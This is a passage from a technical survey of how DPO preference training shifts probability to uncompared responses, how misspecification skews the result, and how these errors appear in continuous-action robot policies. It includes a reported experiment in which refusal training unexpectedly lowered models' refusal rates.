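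Rafailov and colleagues first trained the network to imitate three paths, then trained it on a single preference pair made from two of them. They repeated this with three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss falls to zero once the margin reaches a set value) and with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

With all three losses, a substantial share of the probability moved to paths outside the pair, and the compared paths could lose most of theirs. The lost probability collected on a few unseen paths instead of spreading evenly. Changing $\beta$ had little effect on this pattern. One DPO run at $\beta = 0.1$ seemed to keep much of the probability on the chosen path, but three repeats were noisy and divided the probability differently, as one would expect if the loss doesn't determine where the probability goes. Rafailov and colleagues chose a single pair, an extreme case, to exaggerate the scarcity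 of real preference data.

### How a training step can lower the chosen response

The log-probability of the chosen response often falls during DPO training, even though each step pushes it up. On a single pair, this fall, called likelihood displacement, can happen only if responses share parameters. Suppose instead that each response had its own score, and that the policy turned scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. A small step raises the chosen response's score by $\delta$ and lowers the rejected one's by $\delta$. The chosen response's log-probability then changes by $\delta(1 - \pi_w + \pi_l)$, where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the current probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and this change is never negative.

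Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) analyze the effect of this sharing in language models in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Before each token (a word or part of a word), the network computes a hidden embedding $h$, a vector that represents the text so far. Each token $v$ in the vocabulary has its own output vector $W_v$, and its score is the inner product $W_v \cdot h$. If each response is a single token, the margin grows when $h$ moves in the direction $W_w - W_l$. This movement also changes every other token's score, in proportion to $W_v \cdot (W_w - W_l)$.

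For example, suppose a model learns to prefer "No" to "Never". "Never" is a stronger "No", so the difference between their vectors may point towards "Yes". Say that one direction in the vector space measures negativity, and that the output vectors for "No", "Never" and "Yes" have the values 2, 3 and −2 along it. The difference $W_w - W_l$ along this direction is then $2 - 3 = -1$. Moving $h$ by that amount, with the output vectors fixed, changes the three scores by −2, −3 and +2. If the probabilities started at 85%, 10% and 5%, they become 23.5%, 1% and 75.5%. The model now prefers "No" to "Never" more strongly, but it usually says "Yes".

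Razin and colleagues found this in real models. They prompted each model to say, in one token, whether it agreed with a given statement. They first trained the model on the preferred tokens with ordinary supervised learning, then with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives averages over ten runs, each with a different prompt.

| Model | Preference in training | Preferred token, before and at its lowest | Notable tokens that gained |
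|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", another form of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "Sure" |

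Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. When the chosen and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, probability moved to harmless variants, such as a lowercase "yes". When they had similar meanings, some of it moved to tokens with the opposite meaning. The largest fall in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03, was benign, so the size of a fall does not reliably indicate how harmful it is.

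Earlier explanations for the effect were limited model capacity, interference between many training examples, or the supervised stage before DPO. Interference can't explain these results, because training used only one example, with one-token answers. The effect also appeared in models trained without the supervised stage, and with IPO in place of DPO.

### Longer responses and the refusal experiment

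For responses of many tokens, the hidden embeddings matter as well as the output vectors. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score of a pair as

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

When the score is higher, the model represents the two responses more similarly, and the theory predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The derivation treats hidden embeddings as free parameters, which they aren't in a real network, so the score needed an empirical test.

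The researchers ranked the pairs in two public preference datasets by CHES score and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, subsets with higher scores produced more displacement in every model. The chosen responses lost the most probability in the highest-scoring subset and gained probability in the lowest-scoring one. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had proposed as a predictor, did not predict displacement, and neither did the similarity of the final hidden embeddings alone.

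The same paper contains the clearest example of harm. Razin and colleagues took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and tried to make them refuse more by training them with DPO. They sampled two responses from each model for every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench test set, and a judge model marked each response as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. The training didn't aim to keep the models helpful, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain a drop in refusals.

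During training, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. For more than 70% of the prompts, both sampled responses were refusals, so most of the training taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. As with "No" and "Never", probability moved from both refusals to answers that complied.

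Further runs support this explanation. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of two non-refusals. When Razin and colleagues kept just the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, refusal rates rose, and by more than when they kept all the pairs and added a supervised term to the loss. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also raised refusal rates, but keeping more than that lowered them again.

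This experiment used two fairly small models and a narrow task where good responses are easy to tell from bad ones. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, since DPO often improves performance there. Their theory predicts when the chosen response will lose probability, but for long responses it can't generally predict whether good or bad ones will gain probability.

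### Why likely responses gain the most

Long responses add a second mechanism, because the model predicts next tokens from different contexts once the chosen and rejected responses diverge. In contexts that occur only in the rejected response, DPO only lowers the probability of that response's next token. If each token's score can change independently, a step of size $\eta$ against a token with probability $p$ lowers its score by $\eta(1-p)$ and raises every other token's score by $\eta$ times that other token's probability, so the most likely of the other tokens gain the most.

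Suppose the rejected token has a probability of 1% and three other tokens have 70%, 20% and 9%. After a step with $\eta = 1$, the rejected token has 0.2% and the others have 80%, 14% and 6%. The top token gained ten percentage points, but at most one of those points could have come from the rejected token. The rest came from the other two tokens, which the step did not target.

Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes it as taking probability from every response except the most confident one. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports this pattern in Pythia-410M, a small language model, where the chosen and rejected responses both became less likely while probability concentrated on high-confidence outputs. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) includes a theorem that probability can move to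 uncompared outputs, particularly those that started with a high probability. In the medicines example, C is a likely destination because the reference policy already gives it 30% of the time.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe three related properties of DPO training. The rejected response's probability changes much faster than the chosen one's. Training gradually stops improving the chosen response and only suppresses the rejected one. Finally, both lose probability to responses outside the data. Their derivation takes the gradient of the loss with respect to each probability and divides one by the other:

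$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_l}\Big/\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_w} = -\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}$$

If the chosen response has a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.0001, the gradient on the rejected one is a thousand times larger. If $\beta$ is below 1, then as the rejected response's probability $\pi_l$ approaches zero, the gradient on the chosen response vanishes and the gradient on the rejected one grows without limit.

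This imbalance depends on measuring the gradient per unit of probability. Per unit of log-probability, the two gradients are equal in size and opposite in sign. DPO's gradients on its two implicit rewards are therefore balanced, just as an ordinary reward model's are, although Yan and colleagues contrast the two methods on this point. A more convincing difference is that a reward model's scores don't have to sum to a fixed total, so lowering two of them doesn't force a third to rise.

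Their experiments don't depend on that argument. They trained a small network on four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The chosen responses gained probability at first and then lost it, while the two unseen responses gained. This shift took hundreds of passes over the same pairs, whereas a real DPO run usually makes one. The shift was mild when the compared responses were all likely at the start, as they would be if the policy had generated them.

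Yan and colleagues then tested how the source of training pairs affected two Baichuan2 models, with 13 and 33 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Before DPO, the smaller model gave fully correct solutions to 32.2% of the problems. Its score rose to 37.1% when it was trained on pairs written by the larger model, but fell to 26.8% when it was trained on reference solutions paired with another model's rejected answers. The larger model's score rose from 44.5% to 47.5% with the first set of pairs and to 46.6% with the second. The choice of pairs made a difference of 10.3 percentage points for the smaller model but only 0.9 for the larger one, so the experiment gives only modest support for the theory.

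### When a fall in likelihood does harm

Rafailov and colleagues expect chosen responses to lose some probability on average. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that DPO raises an individual response's likelihood when its true chance of winning exceeds the chance the current policy implies. If a response wins 60% of its comparisons and the policy implies 80%, DPO should lower its likelihood, even though it is chosen in most of its pairs.

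A policy may need to lower the probability of chosen responses to improve, because a chosen response is only the better of two samples, and better ones may exist that nobody compared. A developer wants probability to move to those better responses, but the loss is the same if it moves to worse ones instead.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested how likelihood relates to quality. They trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss at six settings each. A separate reward model compared the outputs with those of other language models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo. The best policies usually lay in the middle of the range, rather than giving chosen responses the highest likelihood and rejected responses the lowest. Very wide gaps between the two likelihoods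 often came with worse results.

Models that assigned a slightly lower likelihood to chosen responses had more varied outputs and higher win rates, up to a point, but models that assigned a higher likelihood recalled facts better on two question-answering tests. How far that likelihood should fall may therefore depend on whether the developer cares more about open-ended writing or factual answers.

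Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that the fall has gone too far. One is a reversal in the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, a measure of how evenly probability is spread among them. During DPO and IPO training, this entropy first rose, as the tokens of the chosen responses became less dominant, and later fell, as other tokens became dominant. The turning point often coincided with the peak in win rate. The other sign, seen with the hinge loss, is a fall in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens. The model then picks unlikely tokens more often and can, for example, switch languages in the middle of a response. The evidence for both signs is correlational and comes from one family of models, with a reward model as the judge. Neither sign measures whether the responses that gain probability are good.

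Repeated training on the same pairs makes harm more likely. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to summarise Reddit posts, using a $\beta$ of 0.01, and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the starting model's. The trained model won 51.8% of the comparisons after one pass through the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three.

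## Would more data or cleaner labels remove the error?

More data would remove some of the error, but some persists with any amount of data. Repeated labels on a pair would bring its margin close to the true reward gap, and comparing more responses to each prompt would leave fewer uncompared responses that could gain probability.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far DPO's average loss on new labels can exceed the lowest loss that any predictor could reach. One of the bound's three parts comes from having too few labels and shrinks as labels accumulate. Another comes from limited capacity, because the network may be unable to produce the scores that best fit the preferences. A larger network reduces this part but may need more labels to train.

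The remaining error arises when no reward function can reproduce people's preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if 70% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, then 84% must prefer A to C. If only 70% do, no three rewards fit all three percentages, even with more labels or a larger network. A separate reward model has the same limitation, since it also gives each response a single number.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can make a policy with limited capacity worse than it was before DPO, even when a true reward exists and honest labels are unlimited.

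### DPO as a projection

DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can give each response any probability, independently of the others. Every reward then has a policy that implies it. In a real network, changing one parameter changes many probabilities. With $d$ parameters and $m$ prompt-response pairs, the rewards that the network can imply form a surface of at most $d$ dimensions in an $m$-dimensional space. *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* (Gopalan, 2025) points out that a reward function has to score every possible string, which takes far more variety than 7 or 13 billion parameters can express. If the true reward lies off the surface, DPO is misspecified, meaning that no setting of the parameters is correct.

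Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO then picks the point on the surface that minimises

$$\sum_{a,a'} n_{a,a'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(a\succ a')\,\big\|\,p_r(a\succ a')\big)$$

Here $n_{a,a'}$ is the number of times people compared $a$ with $a'$, $p^*$ is the true share of people who prefer $a$, and $p_r$ is the share predicted by the implied reward $r$. The result follows because, with many labels, the average loss on a pair equals this KL divergence plus a term that depends only on $p^*$, which training can't change.

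If the true reward is on the surface, every divergence can be zero and the counts $n_{a,a'}$ don't matter. Otherwise the policy must fit some pairs badly, and the counts determine which ones.

### A policy that learns the wrong order

The counterexample has one prompt and three responses, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference policy has $\theta = 0$, so each response starts with probability 1/3. Raising $\theta$ makes $a_1$ more likely and $a_2$ less likely, and lowering it does the reverse. No value of $\theta$ makes both $a_1$ and $a_2$ more likely than $a_3$, although both have higher true rewards.

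The implied reward gaps depend only on $t = \beta\theta$:

| Comparison | True gap | Share preferring the first | Implied gap | Best $t$ for this pair | Number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ over $a_3$ | 1 | 73% | $t$ | 1 | 50 |
| $a_2$ over $a_1$ | 1 | 73% | $-2t$ | −0.5 | 5 |
| $a_2$ over $a_3$ | 2 | 88% | $-t$ | −2 | 5 |

Two of the three comparisons call for a negative $t$, but they have few labels. Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives

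$$50\big(\sigma(t)-0.731\big) + 10\big(\sigma(2t)-0.269\big) - 5\big(\sigma(-t)-0.881\big) = 0$$

At $t=0$ the three terms are −11.6, 2.3 and 1.9. Their sum is negative, so training raises $t$ until it settles at 0.40. At that value, with $\beta = 1$, the probabilities of the three responses are 0.472, 0.212 and 0.316. The probability of the best response has fallen from 33% to 21%, and the average reward from 2 to 1.90. The trained policy implies that 69% of people prefer $a_1$ to $a_2$, but 73% actually prefer $a_2$.

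Multiplying all the counts by a million leaves the solution unchanged, because only their proportions matter. People compared every pair, so missing coverage did not cause the error. The optimiser did not cause it either, because the loss has only one minimum.

Cleaner labels make the error worse. If every label recorded the majority view, the three shares in the table would become 100%. The solution would then move to $t = 1.08$, the probability of the best response would fall to 8%, and the average reward would fall to 1.85.

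Changing how often each pair is compared can help. With ten labels on each pair, $\theta$ moves to −0.43 and the average reward rises to 2.17. If the other two pairs are equally common, the policy moves the wrong way once comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_3$ are more than 3.65 times as common as comparisons of either other pair. But equal counts don't always help. If the reference policy starts at $\theta = 2$ instead, DPO with equal counts lowers the average reward from 1.90 to 1.87, because $a_3$ gains more probability than $a_2$ does. A developer would need to know the true rewards already to choose safe proportions.

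### What two-stage training guarantees

If the first stage of RLHF learns the true reward and the second stage finds the best policy in the class, the average reward can't fall below the reference policy's, however limited the class is. The reference policy is in the class and has a KL penalty of zero, so the best policy's average reward minus its penalty is at least the reference's average reward. Since the penalty is never negative, the best policy's average reward is also at least that high. In the counterexample with $\beta = 1$, two-stage training would reach $\theta = -1.00$ and an average reward of 2.42.

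This guarantee depends on the reward model. If the reward model had the same one-parameter form as the policy, it would also settle at $t = 0.40$, and the second stage would reproduce DPO's bad policy. Shi, Song and colleagues prove the general result in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025). With unlimited data, the two methods do equally well if their networks can express the same rewards. If only the policy is too weak, two-stage training does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better. If only the reward model is too weak, DPO has the advantage.

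Collecting fresh comparisons from the policy during training doesn't always help either. Shi and colleagues give an example with a weak policy in which this online form of DPO does no better than the ordinary one.

They also tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, using a separate harmlessness scorer as the true reward. When they used the scorer itself as the reward model and froze half of the policy's layers, two-stage training beat online DPO. When they weakened the reward model and trained the whole policy, online DPO did better. The experiments were small, with three random seeds each, but the results matched the predictions.

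The policy may be weaker than the reward model in practice because it has to learn a more complicated function. A reward model only has to score a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token according to how well the rest of the response is likely to turn out. Shi and colleagues show that the policy can also need more data. In a task with two-token responses where only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward of the first token, the reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to $k\log d/n$ with $n$ labels, but DPO's shrinks no faster than $d/n$.

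### AuxDPO's extra variables

AuxDPO, the method that Gopalan and colleagues propose, tries to reach the two-stage solution without a reward model. It gives each response in the training data an adjustable offset $\delta(y)$ and adds the offsets to the margin in the loss:

$$\hat r_\theta(y_w) - \hat r_\theta(y_l) + \delta(y_w) - \delta(y_l)$$

The offsets can account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't imply. Without a restriction they could explain all the labels, and the policy would have no reason to change. For a single prompt, AuxDPO therefore requires that

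$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\delta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) = 0$$

The left-hand side is the direction in which reinforcement learning would first move the parameters if $\delta$ were the reward. When it is zero, adding $\delta$ to the true reward does not change two-stage training, as long as the policy stays close to the reference.

In the counterexample, the restriction reduces to $\delta(a_1) = \delta(a_2)$. With $\beta = 1$ and $\theta = -0.5$, the policy implies rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0, up to a constant. Adding offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 gives 1, 2 and 0, and the gaps between them equal the true reward gaps. The comparison counts no longer matter because the adjusted rewards fit every comparison.

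Gopalan and colleagues ran this example with four methods, including DPOP, a variant of DPO that adds a penalty to keep the chosen response likely. The table uses the original rewards of 2, 3 and 1, which give the starting policy an average reward of 2.

| Method | $\theta$ with 50, 5 and 5 labels | Average reward | Average reward with 10 labels per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.40 | 1.90 | 2.17 |
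| IPO | 0.10 | 1.97 | 2.03 |
| DPOP | 0.10 | 1.97 | not reported |
| AuxDPO | −0.50 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

They then trained three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (exam questions) and RewardBench 2 (preference pairs). They measured accuracy as how often a model gave the better response a higher probability than the worse one. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data, and IPO beat AuxDPO in one. The gaps were widest when the models trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and were tested on RewardBench 2. There, DPO changed accuracy relative to the untrained model by +14.3%, +14.1% and −8.2%, from the largest model to the smallest, and AuxDPO changed it by +32.4%, +43.3% and +18.4%.

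The largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, also generated answers to MMLU-Pro questions, and got 25.4% correct before preference training. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO, 32.6% with DPOP and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on MMLU-Pro questions instead narrowed the gap between DPO and AuxDPO, which scored 46.6% and 52.0%. AuxDPO reserved about three times as much memory as DPO on most of the GPUs.

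The language-model experiments didn't include two-stage training, so they don't show whether AuxDPO approaches its solution there.

### Does the argument carry over to large networks?

The general analysis treats the surface of possible rewards as flat near the reference policy, which is accurate only when $\beta$ is large. DPO's usual $\beta$ of 0.1 is not large. The counterexample doesn't need this approximation, though, because its implied gaps are exactly proportional to $\theta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO moves to $\theta = 4.0$ and gives the best response 0.03% of the time. (The average reward is 1.98, since nearly all the probability is on the second-best response.)

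AuxDPO's guarantee depends on the approximation. At $\beta = 10$, AuxDPO would move $\theta$ to −0.050, close to the exact two-stage answer of −0.053. At $\beta = 1$, it would move $\theta$ only to −0.50, half of the exact answer of −1.00.

Tuning $\beta$ does not control the error in the counterexample, where the class contains policies that almost always give the best response but DPO moves away from them at every $\beta$. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, argue that a developer can control DPO's error by tuning $\beta$, whereas two-stage training has a constant extra error when its reward model can't express the true reward. But the extra term in their bound for DPO measures how far the best policy in the class is from the ideal one. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly notes that the policy that fits the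 preferences best need not be the closest one to the target, and that a full theory of the misspecified case would need new assumptions and proofs.

The tiny policy class is a more serious limitation of the argument. In the counterexample, a single parameter has to fit three conflicting comparisons. A large network can probably fit nearly all of its training pairs at once. The number of times each pair appears then has little effect on which pairs the network fits, and the errors are mostly on responses that nobody compared. Missing comparisons therefore seem a bigger problem than misspecification for language models trained on all their weights. That could change if developers collected far more comparisons or trained only a small part of the network.

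Some of the evidence fits this view. When Gopalan and colleagues trained only the last layer, or a small set of added weights, AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO. But it also outperformed DPO when they trained all 8 billion parameters, where misspecification on the training pairs is less plausible. AuxDPO's offsets may help there for another reason, for example by absorbing part of each margin so that the policy moves less.

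The method they ran also differs from the one in the theorem. A large model has far more parameters than there are training responses, so the gradients of those responses are probably linearly independent. In that case, only offsets of zero satisfy the restriction exactly on the training data, and AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO. The version for large models avoids this by replacing the restriction with a penalty on each batch and adding a term that keeps the offsets away from zero. Its results are evidence that this version works, but not that the theory explains why.

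A larger network doesn't help when the form of the policy restricts the rewards it can imply. For instance, a Gaussian policy over continuous actions can only imply rewards that are quadratic in the action, no matter how large a network computes its mean and spread.

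## How does the error arise when actions are continuous?

A robot arm's action is a list of real numbers, such as one torque for each joint. The possible actions form a continuum, and a preference pair compares only two points in it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, point out that two points have measure zero in this continuum, so a policy has no chance of repeating either one exactly. Strictly, then, nobody has compared any of the actions the trained policy takes. Its behaviour depends on how the form of the policy extends the two judgements to all the other actions.

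### From responses to trajectories

In control, people usually compare trajectories, or segments of them, each of which is a sequence of states and actions. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each next state. The environment's factors are the same under the trained and the reference policy, so they cancel in the ratio. The implicit reward of a trajectory $\tau$ is therefore a sum over its steps:

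$$\hat r_\theta(\tau) = \beta\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The margin is the difference between two such sums, and the rest of the DPO loss is unchanged. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) derive this in *Contrastive Preference Learning* as a multi-step generalisation of DPO. Ordinary DPO is the special case in which both segments have one step and start from the same state. Some systems stay closer to ordinary DPO by treating a whole trajectory as one action. *DriveDPO* (2025), which applies the loss to autonomous driving, pairs the best-scoring and worst-scoring of several trajectories that the policy proposed for the same input.

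The terms of the sum have a meaning of their own. Let $V(s)$ be the highest total of future reward, net of the KL penalty, that any policy can expect from state $s$. For the optimal policy,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})] - V(s_t)$$

The right-hand side is the action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action is than what the optimal policy expects from that state. If the environment is predictable and both trajectories run from the same start to the end of the task, the $V$ terms cancel and the margin is the difference in total reward. For segments from the middle of longer runs, they don't cancel, and the margin measures advantage instead. Hejna and colleagues think advantage is closer to how people judge. For example, if reward is given only for reaching a goal, two segments that both miss it get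 the same reward, yet people prefer the one that moved towards it.

Policies in simulated control are usually Gaussian. A network computes a mean for each joint, and the action is that mean plus random noise. If the standard deviation is fixed, the log-probability of an action is a constant minus the action's squared distance from the mean divided by twice the variance.

### A worked example with one joint

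The numbers below are invented, and the example is a calculation, not an experiment.

Let $a$ be the torque on a single joint, as a fraction of the motor's maximum, so that −1 is full power backwards and 1 is full power forwards. In one particular state, the reference policy has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A labeller has compared torques of 0.2 and 0.4 and chosen 0.2. Training can change the mean $\mu$ but not the standard deviation, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The implicit reward is

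$$\hat r(a) = 0.1\cdot\frac{(a-0.3)^2-(a-\mu)^2}{2\cdot 0.1^2} = 5(\mu-0.3)(2a-0.3-\mu)$$

The $a^2$ terms have cancelled, which leaves a straight line in $a$. Once the mean drops below 0.3, the line rises towards lower torques and never turns. The margin is

$$\hat r(0.2)-\hat r(0.4) = 2(0.3-\mu)$$

So the margin depends only on how far the mean has moved, and the chosen torque is not a special value for the loss.

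| Mean | Margin | Implied share preferring 0.2 | Gradient weight | Implicit reward of 0.2 (chosen) | Implicit reward of 0.4 (rejected) | Implicit reward at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 55% | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| −0.12 | 0.84 | 70% | 0.30 | −0.46 | −1.30 | 0.88 |
| −1 | 2.60 | 93% | 0.07 | −7.15 | −9.75 | 8.45 |

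When the mean reaches 0.2, the policy is centred on the torque that the labeller chose, and ideally it would stop there. But the gradient weight has barely fallen, so the mean keeps decreasing. Below 0.2, the chosen torque pulls the mean back up with a force of $(0.2-\mu)/0.01$, but the rejected torque is further away and pushes it down with a larger force of $(0.4-\mu)/0.01$. The net push before weighting is therefore 20 downward at every value of the mean.

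The chosen torque's implicit reward can't exceed 0.05, its value when the mean is exactly 0.2, but the rejected torque's implicit reward has no lower limit. Nearly all of a large margin therefore has to come from making the rejected torque less likely, which this policy can do only by moving its mean away from that torque.

With one hard label, the policy's mean torque keeps falling without limit. When it reaches −1, the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.072. At that point, the implicit reward is −7.15 for the torque the labeller chose and +8.45 for full reverse torque, which was never part of a comparison.

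### The same pair with an honest 70% preference

A hard label drives the margin to infinity in any model, but even a correct, finite margin can do harm when actions are continuous. Suppose the true reward is $-21.2(a-0.2)^2$, so that 0.2 is the best torque and 0.4 is worse by 0.85, the gap at which 70% of people prefer 0.2. With many labels in that proportion, DPO correctly stops at a margin of 0.85, but the mean is then −0.12, well below the best torque.

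The true reward there is −2.2, compared with −0.85 at the rejected torque and −0.21 at the reference mean, so a policy that fits the pair perfectly does worse than either. Maximising the true reward with the same KL penalty means maximising $-21.2(\mu-0.2)^2-5(\mu-0.3)^2$, which gives a mean of 0.22.

The error comes from a form of the misspecification described earlier. The true reward is a curve with a peak, but the reward implied by the policy can only be a straight line. A line that matches the true difference in reward between actions 0.4 and 0.2 keeps rising as the action decreases below 0.2.

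In this honest case, the result depends heavily on $\beta$. The mean moves by $0.042/\beta$, so at $\beta=1$ it would settle at 0.26, an improvement on the reference. Below a $\beta$ of about 0.42 it overshoots the best torque, and below about 0.21 it ends up worse than the reference. A developer who could measure the true reward could tune $\beta$ accordingly.

Going past the chosen action is also sometimes right. If the user wants an object carried as high as possible, the better of two heights is still too low. *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) exploits this with a different method, which repeatedly collects new comparisons as the robot's behaviour changes. One fixed pair doesn't show whether the user wants "lower than 0.4" or "close to 0.2", and the Gaussian with a fixed spread is always updated as if the first were true.

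### What better data, a learned spread or torque limits would change

Suppose people also compare 0.2 with a torque of 0, which has the same true reward as 0.4, and 70% again prefer 0.2. This stops the runaway, but no straight line is higher at 0.2 than at both 0 and 0.4. With equal numbers of labels for the two pairs, the best fit is a flat line, so training leaves the mean at 0.3.

If training can also change the standard deviation $s$, the implied reward becomes a parabola and can have a peak. But with only the original pair, every combination of $\mu$ and $s$ that satisfies $(0.3-\mu)/s^2 = 42.4$ fits the 70% preference exactly. One is the best possible policy for the true reward at this $\beta$, with a mean of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.044. Another has a mean of −1.39 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If gradient descent starts at the reference and adjusts the mean and the logarithm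 of $s$ at equal rates, it arrives at a mean of −0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.089. That mean is less bad than −0.12 but still worse than the rejected torque.

The two changes work well together. With a learned standard deviation and 70% preferences on both sides, the two pairs have exactly one joint solution, which is the best policy. With a single hard label on each pair, the standard deviation shrinks towards zero while the mean stays between 0.1 and 0.3, so the policy loses all its variety but its actions remain in the right region.

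Torque limits cap the damage. A motor that can't go below −1 treats any lower command as −1, so under the hard label the robot eventually applies full reverse power every time. The margin can keep growing after that without changing the robot's behaviour. In the 70% case the limit makes no difference, because −0.12 is well inside it. Many policies pass the Gaussian sample through a squashing function that keeps it in range. The correction for squashing is the same in both policies and cancels in the ratio, so the mean before squashing still diverges under the hard label.

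### Diffusion and flow-matching policies

Many recent robot policies use diffusion or flow matching instead of a Gaussian. They start from random noise and turn it into an action over several steps, which lets them represent several quite different ways of doing a task. Their log-probabilities take too much computation to calculate during training, so versions of DPO for these policies instead use the network's squared error in reconstructing a given action from a noisy copy. The margin then grows when this error falls on the chosen action or rises on the rejected one.

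This is lopsided in the same way as the Gaussian example, since an error can't fall below zero but can rise without limit. Rho and colleagues ran into this problem when they built a DPO baseline for diffusion policies. Training was unstable because the model could lower the loss by reconstructing rejected samples worse instead of reconstructing preferred ones better. They had to cap the rejected term and penalise any increase beyond the cap. Wu and colleagues describe the actions this problem produces as implausible and far from both the chosen and the rejected action.

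Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*. A pretrained model's outputs lie on or near a thin surface in the space of possible outputs. Fitting chosen samples keeps the outputs near that surface, but subtracting the error on rejected samples pushes them off it. They prove that a small enough training step takes an output off the surface if it moves the output at all perpendicular to the surface. They don't prove that every DPO step does this, but in a toy example the samples did leave the surface as they moved towards the preferred region. Their other tests were on images. They expect the problem to be more dangerous in robotics, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

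### Small errors lead to unfamiliar states

The joint in the worked example acts only once, but a real policy acts again from wherever its last action left the robot. A wrong action can lead to a state that appears in no trajectory in the data, where the policy's mean is whatever the network extrapolates. Hejna and colleagues say this is why policies that stray from the dataset's actions perform poorly.

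How quickly the problem worsens depends on whether errors shrink or grow from one step to the next. If each step multiplied the error by 1.1, an error of 0.001 would grow to 0.45 after 64 steps.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that this kind of growth can be unavoidable for policies trained to copy an expert, even in systems where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast. Their result covers policies that are a smooth function of the state plus noise that doesn't depend on the state, such as Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation. On some problems, such a policy's error in operation exceeds the best achievable error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. With discrete actions, the factor is at most polynomial.

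The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that the learner can't use the data to tell apart. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable but would imitate the experts poorly. A policy that imitates well must destabilise one of the systems, and small errors then compound. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing and acting at random both ended with smaller errors than every learned policy.

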